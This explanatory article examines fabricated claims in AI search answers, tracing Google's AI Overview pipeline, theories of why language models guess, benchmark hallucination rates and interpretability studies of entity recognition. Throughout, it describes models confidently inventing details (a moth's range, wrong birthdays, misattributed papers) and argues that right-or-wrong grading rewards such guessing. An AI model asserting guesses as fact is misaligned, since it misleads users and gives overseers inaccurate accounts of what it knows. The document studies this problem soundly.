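# Fabricated Facts in AI Search Answers, Especially in Biology and Other Specialist Sciences

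## How a search engine writes an answer, and what counts as a fabricated claim

A generative search answer is prose that a language model writes from web pages in reply to a search query, usually with links to some of those pages. Google puts its version, the AI Overview, above the other search results and offers longer answers under a separate tab called AI Mode. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a Google figure that more than two billion people see AI Overviews. Chatbots that can search the web also write answers of this kind. Some statements in these answers are false even though everything they name is real. For example, an answer may describe a real species but give it a range or diet that has no basis.

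Little information is available about the moth *Hylesia nigricans*. On the forum of iNaturalist, a website where people upload photographs of organisms for others to identify, a user who occasionally reviews records of this moth started a thread titled *AI (eg. Google) juggle with non-facts and their potential influence on IDs*. When the user googled the moth's name together with "Mexico", Google's AI answer switched almost daily between yes and no on whether the moth lives there. The answers included some facts but cited no moth specialist. Whenever the answer was yes, the user noticed more misidentifications on iNaturalist from outside the moth's range. One answer cited an older forum post by the same user. The user had kept the moth's name and "Mexico" out of the new thread's title, and wondered whether Google's AI would otherwise have used that thread too.

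This is one observer's report, with no counts, dates or saved copies of the answers. People in Latin America use common names such as *gusano quemador* for the caterpillars of several species, so some misidentifications would occur without AI. The wrong Mexican records on iNaturalist could also be a cause of the search engine's "yes" rather than a result of it, since a search engine might draw on them as it does on other web content. The case still helps explain how a search engine writes an answer, because the switching answer and the recycled forum post plausibly arose at different steps.

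### From the query to the results page

The most recent official description of the process is Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. Schwartz (2026) quotes it at length in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. With Google's other documents, it is enough to reconstruct the process fairly completely, although the steps overlap in practice.

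The system first decides whether to write an answer at all. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives two conditions for showing an overview: it should add something to the ordinary results, and Google should have high confidence in its quality. Google also tries to hold overviews back on sensitive topics, breaking news and searches for which the web has few good pages, which it calls data voids. It does not publish the thresholds, so Xu and colleagues measured the outcome from outside by sending 55,393 trending queries to Google from a location in the United States over 40 days in spring 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all queries, 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. About half of the sample concerned sports, so the overall rate is a poor guide to searches about biology. But given the gap between questions and other queries, someone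 who types a whole question about a species is probably much more likely to get an overview than someone who types only its name.

The model next rewrites the user's query as several related searches, a technique Google calls query fan-out. Google's guide for website owners gives the example of a person who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The system might search for good herbicides, which the person didn't mention, as well as chemical-free ways to remove weeds and ways to prevent them. Similarly, if a search for *Hylesia nigricans* led to a related search for *gusano quemador*, the results would include pages about other caterpillars.

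Retrieval takes these queries and returns pages. Google matches the queries against its index, which it builds by crawling the web, and ranks the results with the same systems it uses for ordinary links. AI Overviews also use the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. A forum post that contains both "Hylesia nigricans" and "Mexico" matches the moth query well even if its author knows little about moths, and for an obscure species, few other pages may match the query as closely.

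Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the web domains cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. They infer that Google chooses sources for overviews with a different mechanism from the one it uses to rank results. Fan-out may be a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap, since a page that ranks high for a related search may not rank high for the original one.

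The system then chooses short extracts, or snippets, from the ranked pages. Google says the model receives these snippets as the basis for the overview. This matters for scientific pages, where the sentence that gives a number may be far from the sentence that restricts it to one population or to captive animals. A snippet can include the number but omit the restriction.

The language model then writes the answer. A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is given the text so far. It does this using numbers that its developers adjusted during training on a very large body of text. It picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This procedure does not check whether the resulting sentences are true.

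In a search engine, the model continues a text that includes the query and the extracts, so it is likely to repeat statements from the extracts. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. The model can still use its parametric knowledge, which is whatever it can state from training alone, and the wording of the answer doesn't show whether a detail came from an extract or from training.

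The writing step may have caused the answer about the moth's range to change from one day to the next. Most systems choose words partly at random, and when the evidence is thin, a small difference early in a sentence can change a no to a yes. But the retrieved pages may also have changed, or Google may have changed its software. Schwartz notes, for example, that in November 2026 Google began rolling out an update to its core ranking systems and a couple of days later announced a new model for search, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A user who sees only the finished answers cannot tell which of these caused the change.

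The system then links statements in the answer to retrieved pages that support them. Google calls this corroboration and says the model writes the response first and "then cites and links". If that order is literal, a link in an overview identifies a page that appeared to agree with what the system had already written, whereas a footnote in a scholarly article is supposed to identify where the author found the information. The overviews that Xu and colleagues collected had a median of eight references each.

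In the last step, Google's systems decide which supporting links to show and whether to show them as small icons within the text, grouped cards or a row that the reader can expand. They balance relevance and quality with a clear layout and a diverse set of sources. Google also checks the response before showing it. The reader sees a few paragraphs and some of the links, but not the related searches or the extracts.

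### Truth and support

Any statement in such an answer can be true or false, and the pages the answer cites may or may not support it. All four combinations are possible, and the table illustrates them with *Hylesia nigricans*. The linked pages are imaginary, and the examples assume, as the forum user said, that Mexico lies outside the moth's range.

| | The cited page supports the claim | The cited page does not support the claim |
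|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | "It does not live in Mexico", with a link to a specialist's page that rules Mexico out | "It does not live in Mexico", with a link to a page about the caterpillar's stinging hairs that has nothing on its range |
| The claim is false | "It lives in Mexico", with a link to a page that shows a Mexican caterpillar of another species under the wrong name | "It lives in Mexico", with a link to the page about stinging hairs |

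A reader who follows the link to the page about stinging hairs will find nothing about Mexico and may become suspicious, although the answer was right in one of the two cases. The wrongly labeled photograph is more misleading, because a reader who checks it finds confirmation. This happens outside tables too. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, describes an AI Overview that presented "microscopic bees powering computers" as fact. The page it cited did support the claim, but was an April Fool's joke.

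A fabricated claim is a specific factual statement that is false and that the system produced without evidence for it. Most such claims will fall in the bottom right cell of the table, but the match is not exact. The model may copy a false range from a bad page that the display step then leaves out, so the reader sees an unsupported claim that the system did not invent. A model may also produce a false range without evidence, and the linking step may then find a page that contains the same mistake. Telling these cases apart requires the extracts that the model received, which the results page does not show.

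For this reason outside researchers mostly measure support. Xu and colleagues first split each overview into atomic claims, single facts that a checker can test one at a time, and then had another language model compare every claim with the full text of the cited pages. It gave each claim one of five labels:

- *Clear*: a cited page contains the claim outright.
- *Vague*: a page supports it only in broader or less specific terms.
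- *Ambiguous*: the cited pages conflict. One overview dated Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* to 2024, while its sources gave both 2023 and 2024.
- *Incorrect*: a page contradicts the claim. An overview had the Artemis II mission orbiting the Moon, and the cited text described a loop around it without entering orbit.
- *Omitted*: no cited page deals with the matter. An overview named AXS as a seller of tickets for the Coachella festival, and none of its sources mentioned AXS.

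All five labels describe how a claim relates to a page. "Incorrect" here means that a cited page contradicts the claim, so a true claim would get that label if the page were wrong.

Xu and colleagues count vague claims as supported. In one of their examples, an overview gave an end time for the 2026 Oscars ceremony, but the only source with that time was describing the 2025 ceremony. A similar error in biology would be to give one moth species the wingspan that the page lists for a relative or for the whole genus. A checker with a tolerant rule might accept that answer, even though the number could be wrong for that species.

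### Hallucination, confabulation and what Google says

Most writing on fabricated claims uses the word "hallucination", but authors define it differently. Alansari and Luqman's (2025) survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, defines it as fluent text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". Because of the "or", this definition covers every cell of the table except the top left. The survey classifies hallucinations in two ways. The first separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source lacks. The survey notes that an extrinsic addition can be accurate. The second, taken from earlier work, separates failures of factuality, in which the text departs from known facts, from failures of faithfulness, in which it departs from the input or the user's instructions or contradicts itself. Factuality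 corresponds to the question about truth, and faithfulness roughly to the question about support.

Even specialists can easily confuse contradicting a source with contradicting the truth. Alansari and Luqman define an intrinsic hallucination as a contradiction of the source document. But their example is a model that says Charles Dickens wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, which they describe as contradicting the "ground truth", and the source document matches that only when the source is correct.

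Shao defines hallucination by inaccuracy, so the claim about computer-powering bees counts as one. Google's 2025 account of AI Mode uses the word more narrowly, to mean confidently presenting inaccurate information, and treats misinterpreting a web page as a separate kind of error. The bee claim would probably count as a misinterpretation there. People therefore disagree about how often AI Overviews hallucinate partly because they define the word differently.

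The word "hallucination" is also open to objection. In psychology it means a false perception, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking, and a language model that writes a wrong range for a moth has not perceived anything. Some authors prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for what some patients with memory disorders do when they fill a gap with a false account without meaning to deceive. This term is closer because it concerns statements and gaps in knowledge. It fits the bottom right cell well but the satirical bees badly, since in that case the system had a page and no gap to fill. A confabulating patient also believes the account, whereas these systems, as Shao points out, produce falsehoods without beliefs or any intention to communicate. "Fabricated" has a similar weakness if it suggests a motive, but as defined above it describes only the claim and the missing evidence.

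In *AI Overviews*, a May 2024 blog post about early errors, Google said it built the feature to show only information backed up by top web results, so overviews generally don't make things up as other language model products might. Google repeated this in 2025 and added that it trains the model behind AI Mode with rewards for statements that are likely to be accurate and are supported by the retrieved material. These assurances are mainly about grounding, which means that the retrieved pages support the answer. A system that met them perfectly would still repeat errors from those pages. The current system does not meet them perfectly, since Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not adequately support 11% of the claims they checked. Google is blunter in its help page for users, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, than in its documents about quality. There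 it warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to check important information in more than one place.

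## Why language models guess details about little-documented subjects

The pages that a search engine finds about an obscure species often leave out the detail a user asked for, and the model may then fall back on what it learned in training. This usually works for well-documented subjects, but for little-documented ones, models often produce a specific, plausible and wrong detail when they could have left it out. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example from outside biology in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different wrong dates, none of them in the right season.

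Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses to two stages of training. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict a very large body of text, producing a base model. In post-training, they train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads to some false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing.

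### Writing true statements and recognizing them

The argument about pretraining starts with the task of classifying a statement, such as "The caterpillar of this moth eats oak leaves", as valid or as an error. Writing only valid statements is in a sense harder, because a model must implicitly make this judgment about everything it could write. A model that would classify statements badly should therefore also make errors when it writes.

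To make the link exact, Kalai and colleagues turn the base model into a classifier. They take the set of all plausible statements and divide it into valid statements, V, and errors, E. Half of the test consists of valid statements, each as frequent as in the training text, and the other half of errors picked at random. The classifier accepts a statement if the base model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The result is a lower bound:

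error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes an error. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when a question has one right answer and hundreds of wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures the model's miscalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain. The requirement here is weaker, since statements above the cutoff only need to make up the same share of the model's output as of real text. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero because, if the two shares differed, the model could predict text better by scaling the probabilities above the cutoff up or down.

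The bound comes from adding two cases, one for each kind of mistake the classifier can make. In the first, the classifier accepts an error because the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If it accepts a tenth of all errors, the model must write errors at least a tenth of the time. In the second, the classifier rejects a valid statement because the model gives it too little probability. Suppose statements below the cutoff make up 20% of real text. A calibrated model then also writes such statements about 20% of the time. Nearly all of that 20% goes to errors, because valid statements are few compared with the errors and each one below the cutoff has a tiny probability. The bound includes a factor of 2 because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

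When the training text doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the classifier misclassifies close to half of them, and a calibrated model that answers such questions will be wrong almost every time. The bound applies to any model trained to match the overall pattern of text, so these errors are not caused by writing one word at a time.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from examples and then spell new words, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays and many details about species are arbitrary, so a model can't work out a new one from examples of others. How often it gets such facts wrong depends mainly on how many of them are missing from the training text.

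Statisticians can estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953 in a paper on the population frequencies of species. Suppose an entomologist catches 1,000 moths in a light trap, and 200 of them are the only members of their species in the catch. The chance that the next moth belongs to a species not yet caught is then about 200 in 1,000, or 20%.

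Kalai and colleagues apply the same idea to questions. Their singleton rate is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples. An "I don't know" does not count as an answer. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a single question (the smallest such number, if questions differ).

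Suppose a model is trained on 100 million examples about made-up insects. Each example answers a question, such as which plant a certain species' caterpillar eats, and each question has 501 possible answers, only one of them right. If 20 million of the examples answer a question that appears nowhere else, the singleton rate is 20%. The second term subtracts 0.4 percentage points and the third about 1.5. For a calibrated model, δ is zero, so the model will be wrong at least 18.1% of the time on questions that come up as often as they do in the training data. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get down to roughly the singleton rate, here an error rate of at most 20.1%. With only 1,000 examples, the third term would exceed 100%, making the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

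The model may well memorize all 20 million answers that appear once. Their number indicates how often people will ask questions that the training data never answered, which are the questions where errors are unavoidable. A calibrated base model also tends to produce admissions of ignorance about as often as they appear in its training text. People who write species accounts probably leave out an unknown food plant more often than they write "food plant unknown", so the training text contains few such admissions.

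Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved a similar bound for a model that writes without being asked anything. The later paper added questions and the option of saying "I don't know", but the earlier one helps show which facts are at risk. Its main example is a post about who ate what for lunch, where and why. If half of such posts state a fact found nowhere else, a calibrated model should make up about half of the statements of this kind that it writes. References to scientific articles are different, because most articles appear in several bibliographies and indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore find no statistical reason for a model to invent references, and suggest other causes, such as limited capacity. By the same logic, a calibrated model should have a statistical reason to invent a record of one moth caught at one place on one night, but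 not the title of the paper that first described the species.

These results rest on assumptions that real text does not meet. The theorems assume that the training data contain no errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when the data contain errors. The theorems also assume that the right answer to each question is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, but biology is more regular. Related moths often eat related plants, for example, so a model can do better than chance on a species it has no information about, and its wrong answers will also look more plausible. Search engine users may also ask about obscure details more or less often than the training text mentions them, in which case the singleton rate is a poor guide to the errors they get.

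The earlier paper also defines truth in an unusual way. *Innovation* (2026) points out that it counts a statement as a fact if the statement can occur in the documents from which the training text comes. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. A correct but unrecorded guess about a moth's range would count as a hallucination, but it would not be a fabricated claim as defined earlier, because it is true.

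### Why grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say it does not know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on discourage this. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a scale, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with some made-up details.

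Right-or-wrong scoring gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with probability p of being right averages p points by answering and zero by declining, so guessing is the better choice whenever it has any chance of success. Even a random choice among the 501 plants averages 1/501 of a point.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. The test sets a confidence threshold t and takes away t/(1 − t) points for each error. The expected score from answering is then

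p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for guessing is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So guessing improves the expected score only if the model's chance of being right (p) is above the threshold (t).

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) If a model is 60% sure of a moth's food plant, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should say that it does not know. Over 100 such questions, it would gain 60 points and lose 120 by answering. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the same answers would earn 60 points, and saying "I don't know" each time would earn none. At 80% confidence, answering is worthwhile under both rules, with an expected score of 0.2 points per question when wrong answers are penalized.

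Several school and university entrance exams have penalized wrong answers in this way, as have some earlier tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream tests to do the same, because a few special tests of honesty will not outweigh the many that reward guessing. They also want each question to state the confidence threshold so that models can adapt to it. If the penalty is secret, its size determines whether a model that answers more often or less often scores best.

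Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describes the work as "entirely theoretical". It proves that guessing is the best strategy under common grading rules, but does not measure how much of the guessing in current models comes from those rules. Developers can also reward other things during training, as Google says it does for AI Mode. Post-training can also affect what a model can recall. In a comparison of 31 models, *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) found that models with pretraining alone consistently recalled more facts than versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. A model may therefore get some details wrong that its base version could have supplied.

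### Rare subjects and larger models

Researchers had documented the weakness on rare subjects before this theory appeared. Kandpal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that models answered more accurately when there were more such documents. Mallen and colleagues, in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured a subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views, and found that larger models did better on popular subjects but improved much less on obscure ones. These studies date from 2022 and 2023, so the models they tested are several generations old.

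A larger model may be better at retaining a fact that appears once or twice in its training text, but making the model larger cannot supply a fact that the text lacks. More text helps, though perhaps less than expected. Kalai and Vempala note that in many datasets, the share of items that occur exactly once stays about the same as the dataset grows, because new text brings new rare subjects.

The best recent evidence on model size comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which describes a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. The test has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, each with a short, exact answer. A language model wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The models under test cannot search the web, so the test measures the knowledge stored in their parameters. They are told that it is better to say they do not know than to give a wrong answer.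 Another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 10/40, or 25%, although only 10% of its responses are false.

Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with published parameter counts, larger ones answered more questions correctly but did not consistently guess less. OpenAI's GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, answered only 16% of questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%. These figures imply that GPT-5 gave false answers to about 49% of all the questions and Haiku to about 22%.

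Accuracy has since risen a lot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version of the test in use since October 2026. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the improvement over 39% is, if anything, larger than it looks. But the test does not sort its questions by how much has been written about each subject, so it cannot show whether the gap between popular and obscure subjects has also narrowed.

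### How often current models guess

The tendency to guess still varies widely between leading models. The table gives hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis reported in fall 2026. "Effort" is the setting for how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

| Model | Developer | Effort | Hallucination rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | maximum | 59% | November 2026 |
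| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | maximum | 55% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | maximum | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | high | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | high | 4% | October 2026 |

The OpenAI figures are from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the others are from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that guesses most in this table, is also one of the most knowledgeable, second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy. Fable's hallucination rate can be estimated from its other results. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, is 67. Since it answered 79% of questions correctly, it must have answered about 12% incorrectly, out of the 21% it did not get right. Its hallucination rate is therefore somewhere between 50%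 and 65%, although it gave a false answer to only about one question in eight.

These rates measure how a model behaves when it lacks an answer, and they change separately from its knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% in September, compared with 92% for its predecessor, with what Artificial Analysis (2026) calls a modest increase in accuracy. The rate can also rise when a model improves in other ways. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reports that Carbon improved substantially on Argon in coding and knowledge work but had the higher hallucination rate. At medium effort Carbon's rate is 4%, so additional reasoning seems to make it more likely to answer when it is wrong. The third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards at about 1.7 billion parameters.

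These differences under identical instructions fit the argument that training determines much of the guessing. They don't prove that grading is the cause, because the developers' training data and methods also differ. The comparison is also slightly unfair to models that know more. The questions Fable misses are probably harder on average than those a weaker model misses, and a model may be less able to recognize that it doesn't know the answer to a harder question.

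Results by subject are less informative for biology because the test combines science, engineering and mathematics into one of its six fields, with health as a separate field. Jackson and colleagues found that xAI's Grok 4 did best in both the combined science field and health, although Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall score. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, came seventh in science but sixteenth overall. A model's overall score is therefore an unreliable guide to its answers about science. Artificial Analysis colors its chart of subjects by how each model compares with the others, so the colors show which model is best in a field but not how often it guesses there.

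The models answer the test questions without web pages, so none of these numbers is an error rate for AI Overviews. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Google's new model for search, may also behave differently from Carbon and Argon.

### Whether a model can avoid these errors by declining to answer

Kalai and Vempala say in their introduction that fabricated claims are not inevitable, although their paper's title suggests that they are and other authors have argued so on various grounds. The later paper gives a counterexample, a program that would never hallucinate. It would answer a fixed list of questions, use a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. By the bound above, such a program must have a large δ. It imitates ordinary text poorly, since people rarely say "I don't know" so often.

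The mathematical result therefore concerns base models, which developers train to imitate text. Post-training can reduce errors while making a model less well calibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training, which Kalai and Vempala interpret as the tradeoff their theory predicts. The theory does not rule out training a model to decline to answer whenever it lacks a fact.

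Declining to answer makes a model less useful, though. A model that refused every question would have a net score of zero on AA-Omniscience, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 results, but nobody would use it. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model that stated only recorded facts about a little-known moth could not tell a user that the moth's wings almost certainly have scales, which is a safe inference from other moths.

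A model's reliability depends in practice on how well it can separate remembered facts and safe inferences from guesses. Questions about invented species names test this ability, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models' internal activity carries some information about whether an answer is correct. Gemini 4 Carbon's results suggest that a model can be both cautious and knowledgeable. When Artificial Analysis reported its 11% hallucination rate in October, the model also had the highest net score on the test, which it could not have reached by refusing most questions. It is therefore too strong to say that a finished product will inevitably hallucinate, although even Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%.

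Access to web pages should make the task easier. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to add false statements to a document it has been given, because checking them against the document could remove them. But Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds no clear answer. A model trained this way may supply a food plant or a range that none of the pages mention.

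## How a familiar name leads a model to invent what it does not know

A model may learn a moth's name well and still make up the moth's food plant. Scientific names recur in checklists, museum catalogs, photo captions and lists of synonyms, but the food plant may appear in one article or in none. Models are most likely to invent facts this rare. A false sentence about an obscure species can therefore contain a correctly spelled name, the right family and an invented diet.

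Research on the internal workings of language models suggests that whether a model declines to answer depends partly on whether it recognizes the name in the question. Recognition is a poor guide to whether the model has the requested fact, so the model may invent a detail when it should decline.

### Signals for known and unknown names

A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched these numbers for a sign that a model can recall facts about a name. They studied two small versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

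The researchers first sorted names by what the model could recall. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the names in between. They acknowledge that lucky guesses will have put some names in the wrong group.

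They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate program that rewrites the model's numbers as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a very large set. Each feature is a fixed pattern of numbers that can be present more or less strongly, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a mood. For every feature, Ferrando and colleagues calculated how well it picked out unknown names:

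separation score = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

For known names, they reversed the subtraction. They scored each feature separately on players, films, cities and songs, then ranked the features by their lowest scores. For example, a feature with made-up scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 would rate 0.1 because it fails on one kind of name.

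The features that best separated known names from unknown ones were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Features for unknown names were also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

To find out whether these features affect behavior, Ferrando and colleagues changed the numbers while the chat version of Gemma was reading a question, a technique called steering:

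new state = old state + α × feature pattern

They made the change at the end of the name and at the markers that follow the user's question. They set α so that the added pattern was about twice as large as the state. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name feature made the smaller model decline to answer almost every time, while adding the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often. For example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player, but made up an answer when they added the known-name feature. They also edited the model's weights so that no part of it could produce the unknown-name pattern, and it then declined much less often. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

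The same features also affected how the model retrieved facts. Language models have components called attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones. Some heads carry facts from a name to the place where the answer will go, and these attended more to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name feature, these heads attended less to the name, even if it was a known one.

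Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, and the same features changed how often the chat version declined to answer. They infer that post-training reused a distinction that pretraining had already produced. A model may still report that distinction inaccurately. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, the smaller Gemma model leaned toward "yes" even for names it did not know.

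### A default of declining

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a substitute for parts of the model from 30 million features and traced which features strengthened or weakened others.

One of their test names was Michael Batkin, which Haiku did not recognize. When they had Haiku simply continue the phrase "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When they asked the same thing as a question in a chat, it apologized and said that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. The tracing suggests that Haiku's answers in a chat depend on the following steps:

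1. The chat format itself activates "can't answer" features, which push the model toward an apology.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, which add to that push.
3. If the name is familiar, as with Michael Jordan, features specific to that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. These suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, and the model answers.

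On this account, the model declines to answer by default, and recognizing the name overrides that default. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by strengthening the known-answer features in the question about Batkin. Haiku then named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

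Lindsey and colleagues also traced an error that Haiku made without any interference. They asked it to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it replied that it could not confidently name one. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the team suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer about Karpathy too.

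The person and the paper are both real, but the link between them is false. A species name could plausibly have the same effect. If a model has seen the name in hundreds of checklists, recognizing it may override the model's default of declining to answer, even if it doesn't know the species' food plant. Neither study tested this on species.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to publish. They also report that activating the unknown-name features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, although their account predicts that it should. They had to change features by much more than the features normally vary, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

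### Whether models rely on these signals

Large artificial changes may trigger behavior that has little to do with how a model normally works. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore retested the two Gemma features with realistic values. They confirmed that the features separate known from unknown names and that strong steering with the unknown-name feature makes the model decline. They then took the value that a feature had on an unknown name and copied it into a matching question about a known name:

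strength = (rate of declining with the copied value − normal rate for known names) / (normal rate for unknown names − normal rate for known names)

Suppose a model declines 70% of questions about unknown names and 10% of those about known names. If copying the feature's value raises the second rate to 13%, the strength is 3/60, or 5%. A strength of 100% would mean that the feature alone reproduces the whole difference. In their experiments, Che and Li found that copying the value of either feature reproduced only a small fraction of the difference. The unknown-name feature noticeably increased declining only when they pushed it beyond its natural range. Their method can detect effects at natural values, since it found one for a different pattern, which controls whether the model refuses instructions.

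Che and Li also found that the model answered more accurately when a question used an entity's usual name rather than a rare alias. Copying the value of the known-name feature from the usual name to the alias did not recover the lost accuracy. The accuracy gap between names matters in biology because many species have common names and older scientific names, and an answer may depend on which one the user types.

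The signal may involve more than one feature. Che and Li also tested the average difference between the model's states for known and unknown names, which combines many features. In Llama, adding this difference to known names strongly affected whether the model declined to answer, but removing it from unknown names did little. In Gemma, removing it had the stronger effect, so the mechanism seems to vary between models. Che and Li also cite two follow-up studies from 2026. Galeone and colleagues found that the pattern that detects an invented name can differ from the one that makes a model decline. Vicentino found that steering a single feature in Qwen did not improve calibration, but removing several increased hallucination.

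This criticism weakens the idea of a simple switch more than the idea that recognition matters. Che and Li did not retest Haiku, but their objection probably applies there too, because of how strongly Lindsey and colleagues had to intervene. The separation between known and unknown names persisted in the new tests, but it remains unclear how a model uses that separation to decide to answer.

### Errors that resemble real knowledge

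In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, for 12,293 facts from Wikidata and sorted the wrong answers by how much each one depended on the name in the question. They measured this by blocking the flow of information from the name to the rest of the sentence and recording how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

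One example of an associated error is a model saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Obama's name and Chicago often appear together, and the same association helps the model answer correctly when asked where Obama studied. An unassociated error is closer to a blind guess, such as saying that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland when the model has learned nothing about her.

The frequency of each kind depended on how well known the subject was, which Cheang and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia page views. The table gives their results for LLaMA-3-8B.

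| Subjects | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

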